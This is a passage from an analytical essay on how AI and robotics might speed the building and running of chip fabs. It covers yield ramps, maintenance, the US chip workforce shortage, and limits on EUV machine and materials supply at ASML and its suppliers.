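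They can also give priority to test wafers, since wafers spend much of their time waiting for a free tool. If only 36 of the 90 days are spent on processing and transport, a batch that goes to the front of every queue could finish in 36 days, and ten experiments, each depending on the results of the last, would fit into a year. Only a few batches can have this priority, because each one delays the others.

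Engineers learn more per round by running tests in parallel. A standard container holds 25 wafers, so they can try 25 versions of a step in one run. They can learn even more by changing several settings together. Suppose they test seven settings with eight wafers. If they change one setting per wafer and keep one wafer as a comparison, they judge each change from only two wafers. A well-planned mix of changes lets them use all eight wafers to judge every setting, which cuts the variance of each estimate to a quarter. The results can mislead them if the effect of one setting depends on another, which often happens in a fab, so they may need a second run to check.

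Measuring wafers during the process helps as well. If the fab in the earlier example could detect the fault one day after step 50, about 670 wafers would have gone through that step instead of 18,000. A fab can't measure everything on every wafer without slowing production, so engineers have to choose what to measure. Simulation can help them choose, and it can rule out some settings before anyone tests them on a wafer.

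Together these methods can save far more time than faster analysis. If a ramp needs eight rounds and engineers can do five of them as nine-day short loops, the five short rounds take 45 days and the three full ones take 270. The total is about ten months instead of two years.

### What AI has done for yield and process tuning

Fabs began correcting recipes automatically long before the current AI boom. In an article published by SEMI (2023), Markus Keil, an executive at the optics company Optotune, describes a system from around 20 years earlier. His team measured how much material was left after a polishing step and used the result to adjust the polishing time. The team later built this correction into the tools, which then changed their own recipes. The system handled one relationship that engineers already understood, while machine learning can look for patterns among many measurements.

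The same article describes a machine learning project by DataProphet, which sells AI to manufacturers. Its customer etched wafers by firing ions through a grid, and a grid could pass inspection but still produce badly shaped wafers. DataProphet trained a model on 13 sets of measurements, each with 500 to 2,400 values, to predict the shape the etching would leave. The company says its predictions were accurate to about 0.6 nanometres, the width of a few atoms. Workers could then repair or discard a bad grid before it spoiled any wafers.

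This result is impressive for one step, but it is weak evidence about a whole ramp. A DataProphet marketer wrote the article and didn't report how many wafers the customer saved or whether its yield rose. Fabs rarely publish such figures because their competitors could use them. A stronger test would measure how long two similar production lines, one with the AI system and one without, take to reach the same yield.

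AI also has to rely on the right data. David Park of Tignis, another company that sells AI to fabs, told Semiconductor Engineering that engineers have to label data from test chips so that a model doesn't treat it as normal production data. Today's AI systems could probably find many of these labels in a fab's records, but they would still make mistakes if the records were wrong or if the tool had no sensor for whatever had changed.

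### Could AI skip the physical trials?

The Samsung engineer argues that even a perfect analyst would have to run real wafers. The steps affect one another in ways that no current model fully captures, and a defect can have several causes at once. Some faults appear only when a fab makes wafers in large numbers, and nobody can simulate a fault they don't know about. The engineer still expects AI to speed up the search for the causes of defects and for better settings. The engineer would reconsider the need for real wafers if a simulation could predict yield accurately without them.

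The engineer has relevant experience but presents much of this as judgement, with 70 to 80 percent confidence in the analysis of bottlenecks. The post also says that Claude, an AI model, helped heavily with the research and writing. The post has at least one clear error, giving ASML's output of EUV machines as 65 a quarter in one place and 65 a year in another. This doesn't affect the argument about trials, which rests on how the process works.

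Engineers already use approximate models of quantum effects to design transistors, which weakens the engineer's argument that these effects make full simulation impossible. The argument is stronger for a worn seal or a trace of dirt in a gas line, which is harder to simulate because nobody knows to include it in the model.

Rare faults support the engineer's case well. If a fault affects one wafer in 10,000, a fab has to process about 30,000 wafers to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. That takes 15 months at 2,000 wafers a month, or six weeks at 20,000. AI might notice a warning sign in the tool's sensor data before the fault appears, but it would need to know which signs matter. Chips also have to pass reliability tests. A common one takes 1,000 hours, about six weeks, even though it runs the chips hot to make them age faster than they would in normal use.

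An AI system that picks better experiments could still reduce the number of physical trials a fab needs, learning in four rounds what a team now learns in eight. It could also combine results from hundreds of tools and thousands of past batches, more than any engineer could read. Better analysis couldn't cut a full three-month run to a week, but if each round still took three months, halving the number of rounds would shorten the ramp from two years to one. Short loops could shorten it further.

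The number of trials also depends on whether the process is new. Intel spent years developing its EUV process in Oregon before bringing it to Ireland. A company that copies a working process starts with good recipes and a list of known faults, so it should need fewer trials than the first fab did. AI could make copying easier by comparing every tool in the new fab with its counterpart in the old one.

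Where AI can't shorten a fab's ramp, it may still let more fabs ramp up at once. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt identify a shortage of skilled people as a limit on how quickly AI chip production can grow. If one experienced team can bring up only one fab at a time, an AI system that does most of the team's analysis might let it handle three, though each fab would still take a year or more to reach a good yield.

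## Running and maintaining the plant

Once a fab reaches good yield, it runs day and night, and the owner tries to keep every expensive tool busy. Machines in a modern fab already move wafers and carry out process steps. Technicians still do most of the maintenance by hand, while engineers work out why tools malfunction and wafers have defects.

### What already runs by itself

Wafers travel in sealed plastic boxes of 25, where the air is cleaner than in the room. Vehicles on ceiling rails carry the boxes between tools and lower them on belts to a shelf at the front of each tool. The tool opens the box, and a small robot arm takes the wafers out one at a time. In normal operation, nobody needs to touch a wafer between the first step and the last.

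Some older fabs have ceilings too low for the overhead rails that carry boxes of wafers. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Increasing Roles For Robotics In Fabs*, Christian Felkel of the robot maker Kuka suggests using wheeled robots there instead.

Dispatching software decides which box of wafers goes to which tool next. For example, an etching tool may become free while two boxes are waiting, each needing three hours in the tool. Box A has waited longer, but the wafers in box B have a fresh film that will oxidise unless they enter the tool within two hours. Sending A first would ruin the 25 wafers in B, so the software sends B first. It makes choices like this for hundreds of tools at once. Speakers at a SEMI workshop described training AI agents by trial and error to find better routes through the fab.

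When a box arrives, other software identifies the product and the step, then loads the recipe, which lists the temperatures, pressures, gas flows and times. Sensors take readings while the tool runs, and fault-detection software compares them with readings from good runs. The software can stop the tool or hold the box before more wafers go through. One method presented at the workshop also estimates how much the readings normally vary at each moment, so a small change raises an alarm only when unusual for that part of the step.

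A fab still needs technicians on hand in case a vehicle jams or a wafer breaks inside a tool, so wafer transport is not quite fully automated.

### What people still do

Maintenance is the largest manual job. Technicians replace worn parts on a schedule and repair tools that fail unexpectedly. Many of the parts they remove can be reused after cleaning. Workers in a cleaning shop, often at another company, strip off deposits with chemicals or abrasives, rinse and bake the parts, inspect them and seal them in clean bags.

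Facilities technicians maintain the equipment that supports the chipmaking tools. They service pumps and chillers, change gas cylinders and filters, and keep the water and exhaust treatment running. Karsten and Koslosky describe a one-year Intel apprenticeship for these jobs that covers mechanical, electrical, vacuum and chemical systems. A machine that did the whole job would need a similar range of skills.

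Emergencies are harder to automate because they vary so much. A brief dip in the power supply could stop hundreds of tools at once, many with half-processed wafers inside. AI could quickly identify which wafers are worth saving, but someone might still have to open many of the tools. To prepare for such days, an owner needs more technicians than an average day requires, and robots that handle only routine jobs would not change that.

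### Replacing a worn part in an etching tool

A plasma etching tool uses electrically charged gas to eat away material on the wafer. The gas also wears down the parts around the wafer, including a ring at its edge, and leaves deposits on the chamber walls. Replacing the ring involves seven stages.

To stop the tool, the dispatching software stops sending it boxes, and technicians lock off its power and gas supplies so that nobody can turn them on by accident. AI can help beforehand by predicting when the ring will wear out and choosing a time when other tools can take over the work.

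To purge the chamber, the tool pumps out the process gas, fills the chamber with harmless nitrogen and pumps it out again. If each round leaves 1 percent of the old gas, three rounds leave one part in a million. The tool can do this automatically, but the pumping takes time, and hot parts have to cool.

To open the chamber, technicians let it return to normal air pressure, check for toxic gas and lift the lid. A motorised hinge or hoist can do the lifting.

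To replace the ring, a technician takes out the old one, centres the new one and changes any worn rubber seals. This part needs skilled hands. Joel Warner, an engineer at Samsung's fab in Austin, told an industry meeting that fitting a seal or turning a screw was still a significant challenge for robots. He said the human hand can move in 23 independent ways, and most robot hands can move in fewer.

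*Clean.* The technician wipes deposits off the walls without scratching them or leaving fibres. A robot could follow the same path every time, but it would also have to detect patches that need a second wipe.

To close the chamber, technicians fit the seals and tighten the bolts evenly. The tool then pumps out the air, shuts the valve to the pump and measures how fast the pressure rises. A leak makes the pressure rise, but so does moisture leaving the walls, so the chamber may need hours to dry before the test can reliably detect a leak.

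To requalify, the tool processes dummy wafers to restore the normal coating on its walls, then test wafers to check for particles and measure how fast it etches. Software can run the tests and compare the results with earlier ones. It should also check the tool's programs. Writing for SEMI, Fahad Golra of the software company Agileo Automation warns that a patch that would be harmless on an office computer may change how a production tool behaves.

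A robot that made fewer mistakes might save more time than one that worked faster. Suppose a job takes 12 hours, four of them manual, and one attempt in five fails the final test and has to be repeated. The average time is then 12 divided by 0.8, or 15 hours. A robot that did the manual work twice as fast but failed as often would cut the average to 12.5 hours, while one that worked at human speed and never failed would cut it to 12.

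Lam Research, an American maker of etching and deposition tools, has put a maintenance robot into a customer's production fab and calls it the industry's first. Tim Archer, Lam's chief executive, told investors that the robot had made tools perform more alike and kept them available for longer. A robot whose main advantage is consistency could plausibly produce these gains, but Semiconductor Engineering gives no figures for them. The robot works alongside technicians, so it counts as a machine under human supervision.

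Toolmakers could also avoid the manual work by redesigning the tool. If the ring fitted through the slot that the wafers use, the tool's own robot arm could swap it without anyone opening the chamber. That would also remove most of the purging, drying and testing, which would still be needed if a robot technician opened the chamber to replace the ring.

### AI diagnosis and false alarms

Diagnosing a fault can take longer than fixing it. The SEMI workshop recap says that fab managers spend 40 to 70 percent of their time on unexpected equipment failures, though it gives no source. It also reports that AI that classifies defects can cut the search for a cause from days to hours.

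Workshop speakers warned that AI that relies only on correlations can misidentify the tool causing a defect. For example, most of the bad wafers may have passed through etcher 7, but only because the dispatching software sends etcher 7 the wafers from a faulty deposition tool. Replacing parts in the etcher would waste a day and leave the fault in place. A better system would need to take into account the order of the steps, or suggest an experiment such as sending some of those wafers to another etcher.

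When a system predicts failures, false alarms can outnumber real ones because most tools are healthy at any given time. In a fab with 2,000 tools, 20 of which will fail this week, a system that catches 90 percent of failures finds 18 of them. If it also raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the healthy tools, it adds 99 more, so only 15 percent of its alarms are real. Technicians who opened every suspect tool would have more work than before. With false alarms on 0.5 percent of healthy tools, almost two-thirds of the alarms would be real. A good prediction lets the fab prepare parts and schedule the repair, but someone still has to do the repair.

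### Pilots, targets and hiring plans

Chipmakers have made more progress with robots that inspect equipment than with robots that repair it. UMC, a Taiwanese foundry, has tested wheeled robots on inspection rounds in one of its fabs. The company says the tests were successful and plans to use the robots in all its fabs. It has not yet achieved its larger goal of an "autonomous factory".

GlobalFoundries sees similar uses in older plants. Adrien Plouffe, an automation engineer there, says that one sensor on a mobile robot can replace many fixed sensors at a much lower cost, and that robots can watch equipment that staff rarely or never inspected. Such a robot may improve maintenance without replacing anyone, because staff did little or none of this work before. Plouffe says the biggest challenge is connecting the robots to the fab's other systems. Felkel adds that few companies have experience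 with both mobile robots and chipmaking, which could slow the spread of robots that already work.

Warner expects humanoid robots to work alongside people for some time before any fab becomes fully autonomous. SEMI's workshop recap is more optimistic and describes the "lights out" factory, which runs without people, as an engineering roadmap. But its examples are mostly about sensing, routing and diagnosis.

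Pearl Chang Esau, a workforce consultant for TSMC Arizona, estimates that the company's Arizona project will create 25,000 jobs over the next decade or so, half of them for locally hired technicians, according to KPBS's *Community colleges rush to expand semiconductor training as labor shortage looms*. The project covers about a dozen chipmaking and packaging plants, or roughly 1,040 such technicians per plant.

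That is about the number of technicians a leading-edge fab employs today. McKinsey estimates that a fab with 20,000 to 45,000 wafer starts per month has 950 to 1,200 technicians, plus 1,100 to 1,350 engineers. The match may be partly a coincidence, because companies have a political reason to promise jobs and packaging plants have different needs. Still, TSMC does not seem to be planning for fabs without technicians in the next ten years.

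Like TSMC, Samsung and the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix help pay for college training programmes. All three are also bringing hundreds of experienced engineers and technicians from Asia to their new American plants. Micron has helped set up a network of universities in the north-eastern United States to train future staff. This does not rule out rapid automation later, since training a few thousand people is a cheap precaution for a company spending tens of billions.

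### Wages and uptime

If the low ends of McKinsey's staff and output ranges describe one fab and the high ends another, the smaller fab employs 2,050 engineers and technicians and the larger one 2,550. The larger fab has more than twice the output with only a quarter more staff, so it needs about 57 people for every 1,000 monthly wafer starts, compared with about 103 at the smaller fab. Building bigger fabs therefore already saves labour per wafer.

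Running all week also requires more staff. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one post filled at all times takes four people working 42 hours each. If all the technicians worked rotating shifts, about 240 to 300 would be on duty at once in a fab with 2,000 tools, or one for every seven or eight tools. A robot that could do one technician's work around the clock would replace four jobs.

Even so, labor is a small part of the cost of a leading-edge fab. At an assumed $150,000 each, including benefits, 2,300 staff cost $345 million a year. A $20 billion plant written off over five years costs $4 billion a year, almost 12 times as much. Buildings last longer than tools, but if $15 billion of tools are written off over five years and a $5 billion building over 20, the plant still costs $3.25 billion a year, more than nine times as much as labor.

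The owner bears this cost whether or not the tools run. On the five-year figures, it comes to about $457,000 an hour, compared with $39,000 for the staff. One percent of a year's write-off is $40 million, enough to pay 267 people for a year. If a fab can sell everything it makes and at least covers its costs, automation that raised output by 1 percent without replacing anyone would be worth at least as much as automation that cut 267 jobs and left output unchanged.

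The risk of damage can also outweigh the savings on wages. If a technician costs $75 an hour, a robot that saves eight hours of the technician's work on a job saves $600. But if the robot causes one extra accident in every 1,000 jobs, and each accident costs $1 million in repairs and lost output, the extra accidents cost an average of $1,000 a job, and the owner would do better to keep the technician.

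According to the SEMI recap, an unplanned stoppage can cost up to $1 million an hour. That is plausible if a whole fab stops and loses sales, but one broken tool usually costs much less. If a fab has 20 identical etchers and needs only 16 at a time, the others can take over when one fails. A stoppage costs the most at the tool that limits the whole fab's output, so better maintenance would save the most money there, but a robot's mistake would also cost the most.

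When demand for chips falls, a fab with unsold capacity loses little if a tool stops, so saving on wages becomes more attractive. Wages also matter more in old fabs that have finished writing off their tools. But these fabs may lack the space or digital connections that robots need, and their owners may not want to spend much on such old plants.

### The estimated shortage of 157,000 workers

In July 2026, McKinsey, the SEMI Foundation and the National Network for Microelectronics Education, a federally supported training network, published an analysis of the American chip workforce. Quinn reports its main figures in *McKinsey Study Puts New Numbers on U.S. Chip Workforce Challenge*. The analysis estimates that the industry will need 189,000 additional workers between 2026 and 2030: 104,000 engineers, 73,000 technicians and 12,000 computer scientists. The projected supply is about 62,000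 people, which leaves a gap of 127,000. The upper estimate of the gap is 157,000.

The upper estimate probably leaves out training programmes funded by the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. Quinn says these programmes should add about 31,000 workers. Without them, the supply would fall to about 31,000 and the gap would grow to 158,000, almost exactly the upper estimate. This would also explain why TechEd Magazine says the gap exists "even under optimistic assumptions", while the Washington Examiner's *157,000 workers short* (2026) says the figure assumes that the country trains people at the present rate. An earlier forecast, McKinsey's *Reimagining labor to close the expanding US semiconductor talent gap*, also based its range on the programmes, with a shortage of 59,000 by 2029 if they met their goals and 146,000 if they fell short.

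McKinsey's *Closing the Semiconductor Talent Gap* (2024) explains that the company's earlier forecast estimated demand for workers by multiplying the total capacity of announced fabs by standard staffing ratios. For supply, it assumed that the number of graduates would grow by 2 percent a year and that the share of engineers entering the chip industry would stay at 3 percent. The 2026 analysis probably uses a similar method, since it also relies on announced investments and the 3 percent figure, though it adds a survey of employers.

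A forecast of this kind assumes that neither employers nor workers will change their behaviour. If higher pay raised the chip industry's share of engineering graduates from 3 to 6 percent, it would get twice as many new engineers. Delays to the announced fabs would reduce demand for workers. If AI let fabs manage with 30 percent fewer new engineers, they would need 31,000 fewer people, as many as all the CHIPS Act programmes are expected to supply.

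The total also covers far more than the staff of new leading-edge fabs. Manufacturing accounts for 74 percent of the demand, or about 140,000 jobs. But the $390 billion of announced investment behind the forecast would pay for only about 20 fabs at $20 billion each, which would need 46,000 people at 2,300 per fab. Many of the other jobs are probably in packaging, materials and older types of chips, where each billion dollars invested creates more jobs. Some of the demand may also come from replacing people who leave.

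Estimates of the worker shortage have varied widely. *America Faces Significant Shortage of Tech Workers in Semiconductor Industry* (2023), from the American chip industry's trade association, SIA, predicted a shortage of 67,000 workers by 2030. The publishers of the latest estimate have an interest in a large number, because the analysis recommends continued public funding and a training network run by the SEMI Foundation helped publish it.

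In the survey, 73 percent of employers reported significant difficulty filling engineering jobs, compared with 48 percent for technician jobs.

### Twelve-week courses or robots

Training technicians can take much less time than training engineers. Rio Salado College in Arizona opened a free 12-week course to the public in the autumn of 2026, according to KPBS. Students learn the procedures with virtual-reality headsets, then spend about 20 hours in a university clean room. About 15 years ago, Intel required a two-year degree for its entry-level jobs.

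The classes are still small, with about a dozen students at Rio Salado this term. If 200 colleges each taught four classes of 12 a year, they would train 9,600 people a year, or 38,400 in four years, about half of the 73,000 technicians in the forecast. Doubling the class size would cover the rest, but TechEd Magazine reports shortages of teachers and clean-room time.

Courses also need to match the timing of hiring. Short courses and apprenticeships tied to employers' hiring place 70 to 90 percent of their graduates, according to the July analysis. But Karsten and Koslosky report that more than 900 people finished a ten-day course in Arizona, and many of those surveyed afterwards were still looking for work because employers had slowed hiring. Demand is expected to rise faster after 2027, according to the July analysis, so some people may have trained too early.

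Training people looks like a safer way to fill the technician jobs needed by 2030 than relying on robots, which are unlikely to be ready sooner. A college can train a technician in three months, and an employer can finish the training on the job. Robot makers still have to solve problems such as fitting seals. Toolmakers and fabs would then have to test the robots on many kinds of tools, and specialists would have to install them.

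A 12-week course doesn't produce an experienced technician. Employers still have to teach new staff how to work on the company's tools, and the foreign experts now training Americans can't do so indefinitely at every new plant. AI systems could direct beginners and supply some of the knowledge they lack, long before robots could do the whole job.

Short courses do little for the larger shortage of engineers. A student who began a four-year degree in autumn 2026 would graduate in 2030. Engineers new to the industry usually need another one to two years of training, according to Karsten and Koslosky, so that student would become fully productive in 2031 or 2032, after the forecast ends. Employers could recruit engineers sooner from other industries or, if immigration rules allowed it, from abroad. AI could also help with engineers' work sooner than with technicians' work, because much of an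 engineer's work is studying data and choosing what to test next.

Robots would have a greater advantage if chipmaking kept growing for decades. Colleges have to train each new technician, but once one robot had learned a repair, its maker could copy the software to thousands of others. The copies would still need testing on each type of tool, but the cost of teaching the skill would no longer rise with the number of fabs.

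## Making the equipment and materials a foundry buys

Even if robots did every job on the building site, most of the cost of a new fab would stay the same. Construction labour accounts for 11 to 15 percent of the price of a $20 billion plant on the earlier estimate, and process tools for 70 to 80 percent. Other companies make those tools, along with the wafers, chemicals and gases that the fab uses every day, and their factories also have labour shortages and long waits.

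ASML's sales per employee give a rough idea of how much labour goes into the tools. According to ASML's *Strategic report*, the company had sales of €32.7 billion in 2025 and more than 44,000 employees, or about $830,000 of sales per employee. At that rate, $15 billion of tools would take about 18,000 person-years of work, roughly what Exyte estimates for building the whole fab. The true total is probably higher, because this leaves out workers at the toolmakers' suppliers, and ASML alone has 5,100 of those.

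### Light, mirrors and stages

An EUV machine fires a laser at tiny drops of molten tin in a vacuum, turning the tin into an extremely hot gas that gives off extreme ultraviolet light. The latest machines do this 60,000 times a second, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*. The German company Trumpf supplies the laser, and ASML builds light sources in San Diego. Technicians assemble and align the parts, then run the source to check that its power stays steady. A robot might speed up the assembly, but it wouldn't shorten a test that has to run for a set number of hours.

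Nearly every material absorbs this light, even air and glass, so the machine uses mirrors in a vacuum instead of lenses. Carl Zeiss SMT, part of the German optics group Zeiss, makes the mirrors, which have more than 100 very thin layers. Each mirror still absorbs about 30 percent of the light that reaches it, so less than 3 percent is left after ten reflections. Small improvements in the coating are worth a lot of effort because about 15 percent more light would reach the wafer if every mirror reflected 71 percent instead of 70.

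Zeiss polishes each mirror, measures it and polishes it again until the remaining bumps are smaller than an atom. Computers already control much of the polishing, so a robot with good hands would add little. Measuring such tiny errors and deciding how to correct them is harder. This takes specialised instruments and people who know how to use them, and Zeiss would need more of both to make many more mirrors.

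The mask and the wafer ride on stages, platforms that move very quickly and accurately. Patterns from two of the current machines should line up to within 0.9 nanometres, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. A small change in temperature can shift a metal part by more than that, so engineers have to keep testing and adjusting the stages. AI could shorten this work by suggesting which of many settings to change after each test.

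### Final assembly and the single supplier of mirrors

ASML puts the main modules together in clean rooms in Veldhoven, the Netherlands. *ASML plans to build at least 60 EUV machines this year* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that each machine takes months to assemble and that a single missing part can stop the work. If a machine needed parts from 500 suppliers, and each delivered on time 99.5 percent of the time, only about 8 percent of machines would have every part on time. ASML can avoid most of these delays by keeping spare parts in stock, but stocking mirrors is harder when every new set goes straight into a machine.

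ASML can't buy the mirrors from any company but Zeiss. According to longform.social, ASML warns in its annual report that it would be "materially unable to conduct its business" if Zeiss could not maintain or expand production. heise online's *Lithography systems* (2026) says that ASML can raise its output only gradually because it depends so heavily on suppliers such as Zeiss and Trumpf.

The time a machine spends in final assembly also limits how many ASML can build in the same clean rooms. If each machine occupied an assembly bay for five months, ASML would need 27 bays to build 65 machines a year. If each took four months, the same bays could produce 81. ASML could cut assembly time by sending separately tested modules straight to the customer, as it did for Intel. Suppliers would still have to deliver 16 more sets of parts a year.

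### Output, orders and the queue

ASML delivered 44 standard EUV machines in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). The industry calls these low-NA, to distinguish them from the newer High-NA type, of which ASML sold about four that year. ASML (2026) said in July that it had capacity for about 65 standard machines in 2026. It planned to increase that by 30 percent in 2027, to about 85 machines, and was looking into another 30 percent increase for 2028, to about 110.

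By July, ASML had orders for nearly all of its 2027 output. Sterling and Vifflin report in *ASML will be unable to meet AI-driven customer demand in 2027, 2028* (2026) that by October the company no longer expected to satisfy all its customers in 2027 or 2028, and some customers were asking to place orders for 2029 and 2030.

A company that tried to order its first EUV machine in December 2026 would therefore probably have to wait until at least 2028 for delivery. That is later than SpaceX's target date for the first phase of Terafab, so if that phase needs EUV machines, SpaceX must either already have a place in the queue or get machines through Intel.

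### How many fabs a year's output can equip

The number of EUV machines a fab needs depends on how many wafers it processes and how many times each wafer needs EUV light. ASML's current model can print 220 wafers an hour, or about 158,000 in a 30-day month if it never stops. But it does stop for maintenance, and some layers take longer because they need more light. At 60 percent of the maximum, it would print about 95,000 wafers a month.

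A wafer goes through the machine once for each layer printed with EUV light. If each wafer needs 20 passes, one machine can support 4,750 wafer starts per month, so a fab with 45,000 monthly wafer starts needs about ten machines. A smaller fab, or one that uses EUV for fewer layers, might need only five. If each wafer needed 25 passes and the machines reached only half of their maximum output, the larger fab would need 15.

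| EUV machines per fab | Fabs equipped by 65 machines (2026) | By 85 (2027) | By 110 (2028) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 17 | 22 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 8.5 | 11 |
| 15 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 7.3 |

Some of these machines go to memory makers rather than to foundries and other makers of logic chips. Memory makers accounted for 46 percent of ASML's equipment revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Tom's Hardware reports. If they take the same share of EUV machines, 2026 output would equip about three and a half large logic fabs at ten machines each. The number of new fabs is probably lower, since chipmakers also put some machines into existing plants.

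Chipmaking capacity is growing faster than the number of machines. In July, Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, told investors that the 30 percent increase in machines planned for 2027 would add about 45 percent more wafer capacity, because the machines would be newer, faster models (Statementdog's transcript of the call, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). ASML also sells upgrades for machines that chipmakers already own. A faster machine needs no extra set of mirrors from Zeiss, so better engineering can get around part of the manufacturing limit.

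### The rest of the tools

An EUV machine costs about $180 million, according to Tom's Hardware, so ten would cost $1.8 billion, or only 12 percent of a $15 billion tool budget. Most of the rest goes to machines that deposit, etch, clean and measure, from companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The fab also needs older lithography machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which still print most of the layers on an advanced chip. ASML makes about 130 of its best DUV machines a year and plans to increase that number at the same rate as its EUV output.

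Chipmakers can choose between two or three suppliers for many of these tools, so the supply is less fragile than for EUV machines. But a fab that has developed its process on one company's etching tool can't easily switch to another's, because engineers would have to repeat many of the test runs. For a few tools, chipmakers have hardly any choice of supplier. Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that coat wafers for EUV printing and develop them afterwards, and the Japanese company Lasertec dominates the market for machines that inspect EUV masks using EUV light.

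Toolmakers also compete for the same components, such as high-purity valves. These valves have to open and close for years without leaking or shedding particles into the gas. Manufacturers machine and polish the metal, assemble the valves in a clean room and test them for leaks. The Swiss company VAT is the largest maker of valves for vacuum chambers, and companies such as Fujikin in Japan and Swagelok in the United States make valves for gas lines. In 2022, several toolmakers delivered machines late, partly because they couldn't get enough valves, pumps and ordinary computer chips.

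Robots could do more of this work than they can on a building site. A valve factory makes thousands of similar parts under steady conditions, so a machine built to assemble one type of valve would get regular use. But ASML probably makes too few EUV machines to justify a separate robot for each assembly step.

### Wafers, chemicals and gases

Materials cost far less than tools, but a fab needs a constant supply of them. One with 45,000 wafer starts per month uses 540,000 wafers a year for its products alone. Five companies, from Japan, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea, make most of the world's 300-millimetre wafers. They melt very pure silicon in a quartz crucible, dip in a small crystal and slowly pull out a much larger one, which machines then slice and polish. Pulling the crystal too fast causes defects, so a company that wants to make more wafers has to add furnaces and often build a new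 factory. GlobalWafers, the Taiwanese producer, broke ground on a plant in Sherman, Texas, in late 2022 and opened it in May 2025. That is about as long as it takes to build a fab in the United States.

The crucibles depend on an even narrower source, because much of the purest quartz comes from mines around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. Hurricane Helene stopped the mines in September 2024, but they restarted within weeks, soon enough to avoid a serious wafer shortage.

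Japanese companies make most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive liquid used in patterning. Mixing more of it is easier than making more EUV mirrors, but each photoresist works with a particular process, and a slight change in an ingredient can ruin wafers. A new supplier may produce a sample in months but then wait much longer while a chipmaker tests it on full production runs. VerWey notes that many chipmaking materials have a limited shelf life, so buyers can't rely entirely on stockpiles either.

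Getting permits can take longer than production. VerWey argues that making more of these raw materials and chemicals in the United States would often require new mines or refineries, which need extensive permits. A refinery would need these permits even if robots ran it entirely. VerWey suggests that working with allied countries that already have such plants may be quicker.

Two disruptions show how quickly companies can replace some materials. In July 2019, Japan tightened controls on exports to South Korea of photoresist and very pure hydrogen fluoride, which fabs use for cleaning and etching. Six months later, the South Korean government announced that a local company, Soulbrain, could mass-produce hydrogen fluoride of the required purity. In 2022, Russia's invasion of Ukraine stopped production at companies there that supplied about half of the world's chip-grade neon, a gas used in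 DUV lasers. Neon prices rose sharply, but chipmakers used their stocks, recycled more gas and found other suppliers, and most fabs kept running.

These problems were easier to solve than a shortage of EUV machines would be, because Soulbrain already made chemicals for chips and other countries could already purify neon. A shortage of materials is most dangerous when production depends on a recipe that one company keeps secret or a plant that doesn't have a permit yet.

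### The case for money and AI

Toolmakers may expand slowly because of how they organise and finance their work, not because of any physical limit. ASML's recent growth offers some support for this view. Its output of standard EUV machines is on course to rise by 48 percent in 2026, from 44 to 65. According to Statementdog, chief executive Christophe Fouquet told investors in July that ASML could reach even the 2028 figure of 110 within its existing sites by making better use of its clean rooms. Some of that space is new, however, as Jacobs reports that ASML has enlarged its clean rooms in the United States, Germany and South Korea.

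A forecasting mistake also slowed ASML's production of DUV machines. In 2025, ASML told Zeiss to prepare for far fewer of its most advanced DUV machines than customers later wanted, and output was weak in the first half of 2026. Output then recovered quickly, and ASML sold 45 of these machines in the third quarter, more than a third of its target for the year. A better forecast could have prevented much of this delay without changing how people polish or assemble the parts. AI could help produce such forecasts, though ASML would still need to persuade its suppliers to spend money before orders arrive.

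ASML also admits that its own organisation has slowed it down. Fouquet says in the annual report that rapid growth has made some ways of working less agile, and that engineers want to spend their time on engineering instead of slow procedures. In January 2026, the company announced a reorganisation that could cut 1,700 jobs overall, mainly in management. ASML has also invested €1.3 billion in Mistral AI, a French AI company, partly to use AI in its own research and operations. If ASML's procedures are as slow as its engineers say, AI could save a good deal of office time even if it did none of the physical work.

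Money could also reduce the risk of expanding. Zeiss has little reason to build a mirror factory for orders that may disappear in three years, but a government or a group of chipmakers could pay for the factory in advance and accept the loss if demand fell. Chipmakers did something similar in 2012, when Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought shares in ASML and promised almost €1.4 billion for its research, largely to speed up EUV. Even with that money, ASML didn't ship its first EUV system for high-volume manufacturing until 2018.

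### Skills that spread slowly

People who expect slower growth point to tacit knowledge, the skills that experienced workers have but can't fully write down. For example, an engineer may recognise from a slightly odd measurement that a mirror has moved in its mount, because they saw the same thing happen years ago. New staff learn these skills by working beside someone who has them, and that limits how fast a company can grow.

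If each specialist can train one newcomer at a time and the training takes two years, the number of specialists can at most double every two years. If only one specialist in four has time to teach, the number grows by 25 percent in two years, or about 12 percent a year. ASML plans to raise output by 30 percent a year, so either few of its jobs need such long training or its specialists are becoming more productive. With one specialist in four teaching, an AI system that cut the training to one year would let the number of specialists grow by 25 percent a year instead of 12.

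New technology takes even longer to move from the laboratory to the factory. ASML released its first prototype EUV system in 2010. The light source produced one watt of EUV light, far too little for volume production, and the first high-volume machine shipped eight years later. High-NA took almost ten years of work. These examples are better evidence about inventing a machine than about copying one, but they give reason to doubt that a newcomer could soon offer a replacement for EUV.

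In 2022, ASML planned to reach a capacity of 90 EUV machines a year by 2025 or 2026, according to Evertiq's *ASLM plans to adjust capacity to meet future demand*. It sold 48 in 2025, including the High-NA machines. This shortfall isn't strong evidence that EUV production can't grow quickly, because customers didn't need 90 machines that year. ASML expected customers to add about 30 percent more EUV capacity in 2025 than in 2024 with about the same number of machines, because each new machine could print more wafers, according to AllMind's *ASML Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025).

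The missed target still matters because the capacity wasn't ready when demand returned. ASML now plans to make only about 85 standard machines in 2027, though customers want more and it once expected to have capacity for 90 by 2026. Suppliers seem unwilling to keep expensive equipment and trained people idle for years in case orders pick up. The problem is financial as well as technical, but more money in 2026 can't give technicians the experience they would have gained since 2022.

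### China's attempts to do without ASML

China has the money to replace ASML and a strong reason to do so, because Dutch export controls have kept EUV machines out of the country since 2019. SMIC, its largest foundry company, has made fairly advanced chips, of the 7-nanometre generation, with older DUV machines by printing the pattern for a single layer in several passes. This can take up to 34 patterning steps, compared with nine using EUV, according to Tom's Hardware. The extra steps make each chip slower to produce and give it more chances to fail.

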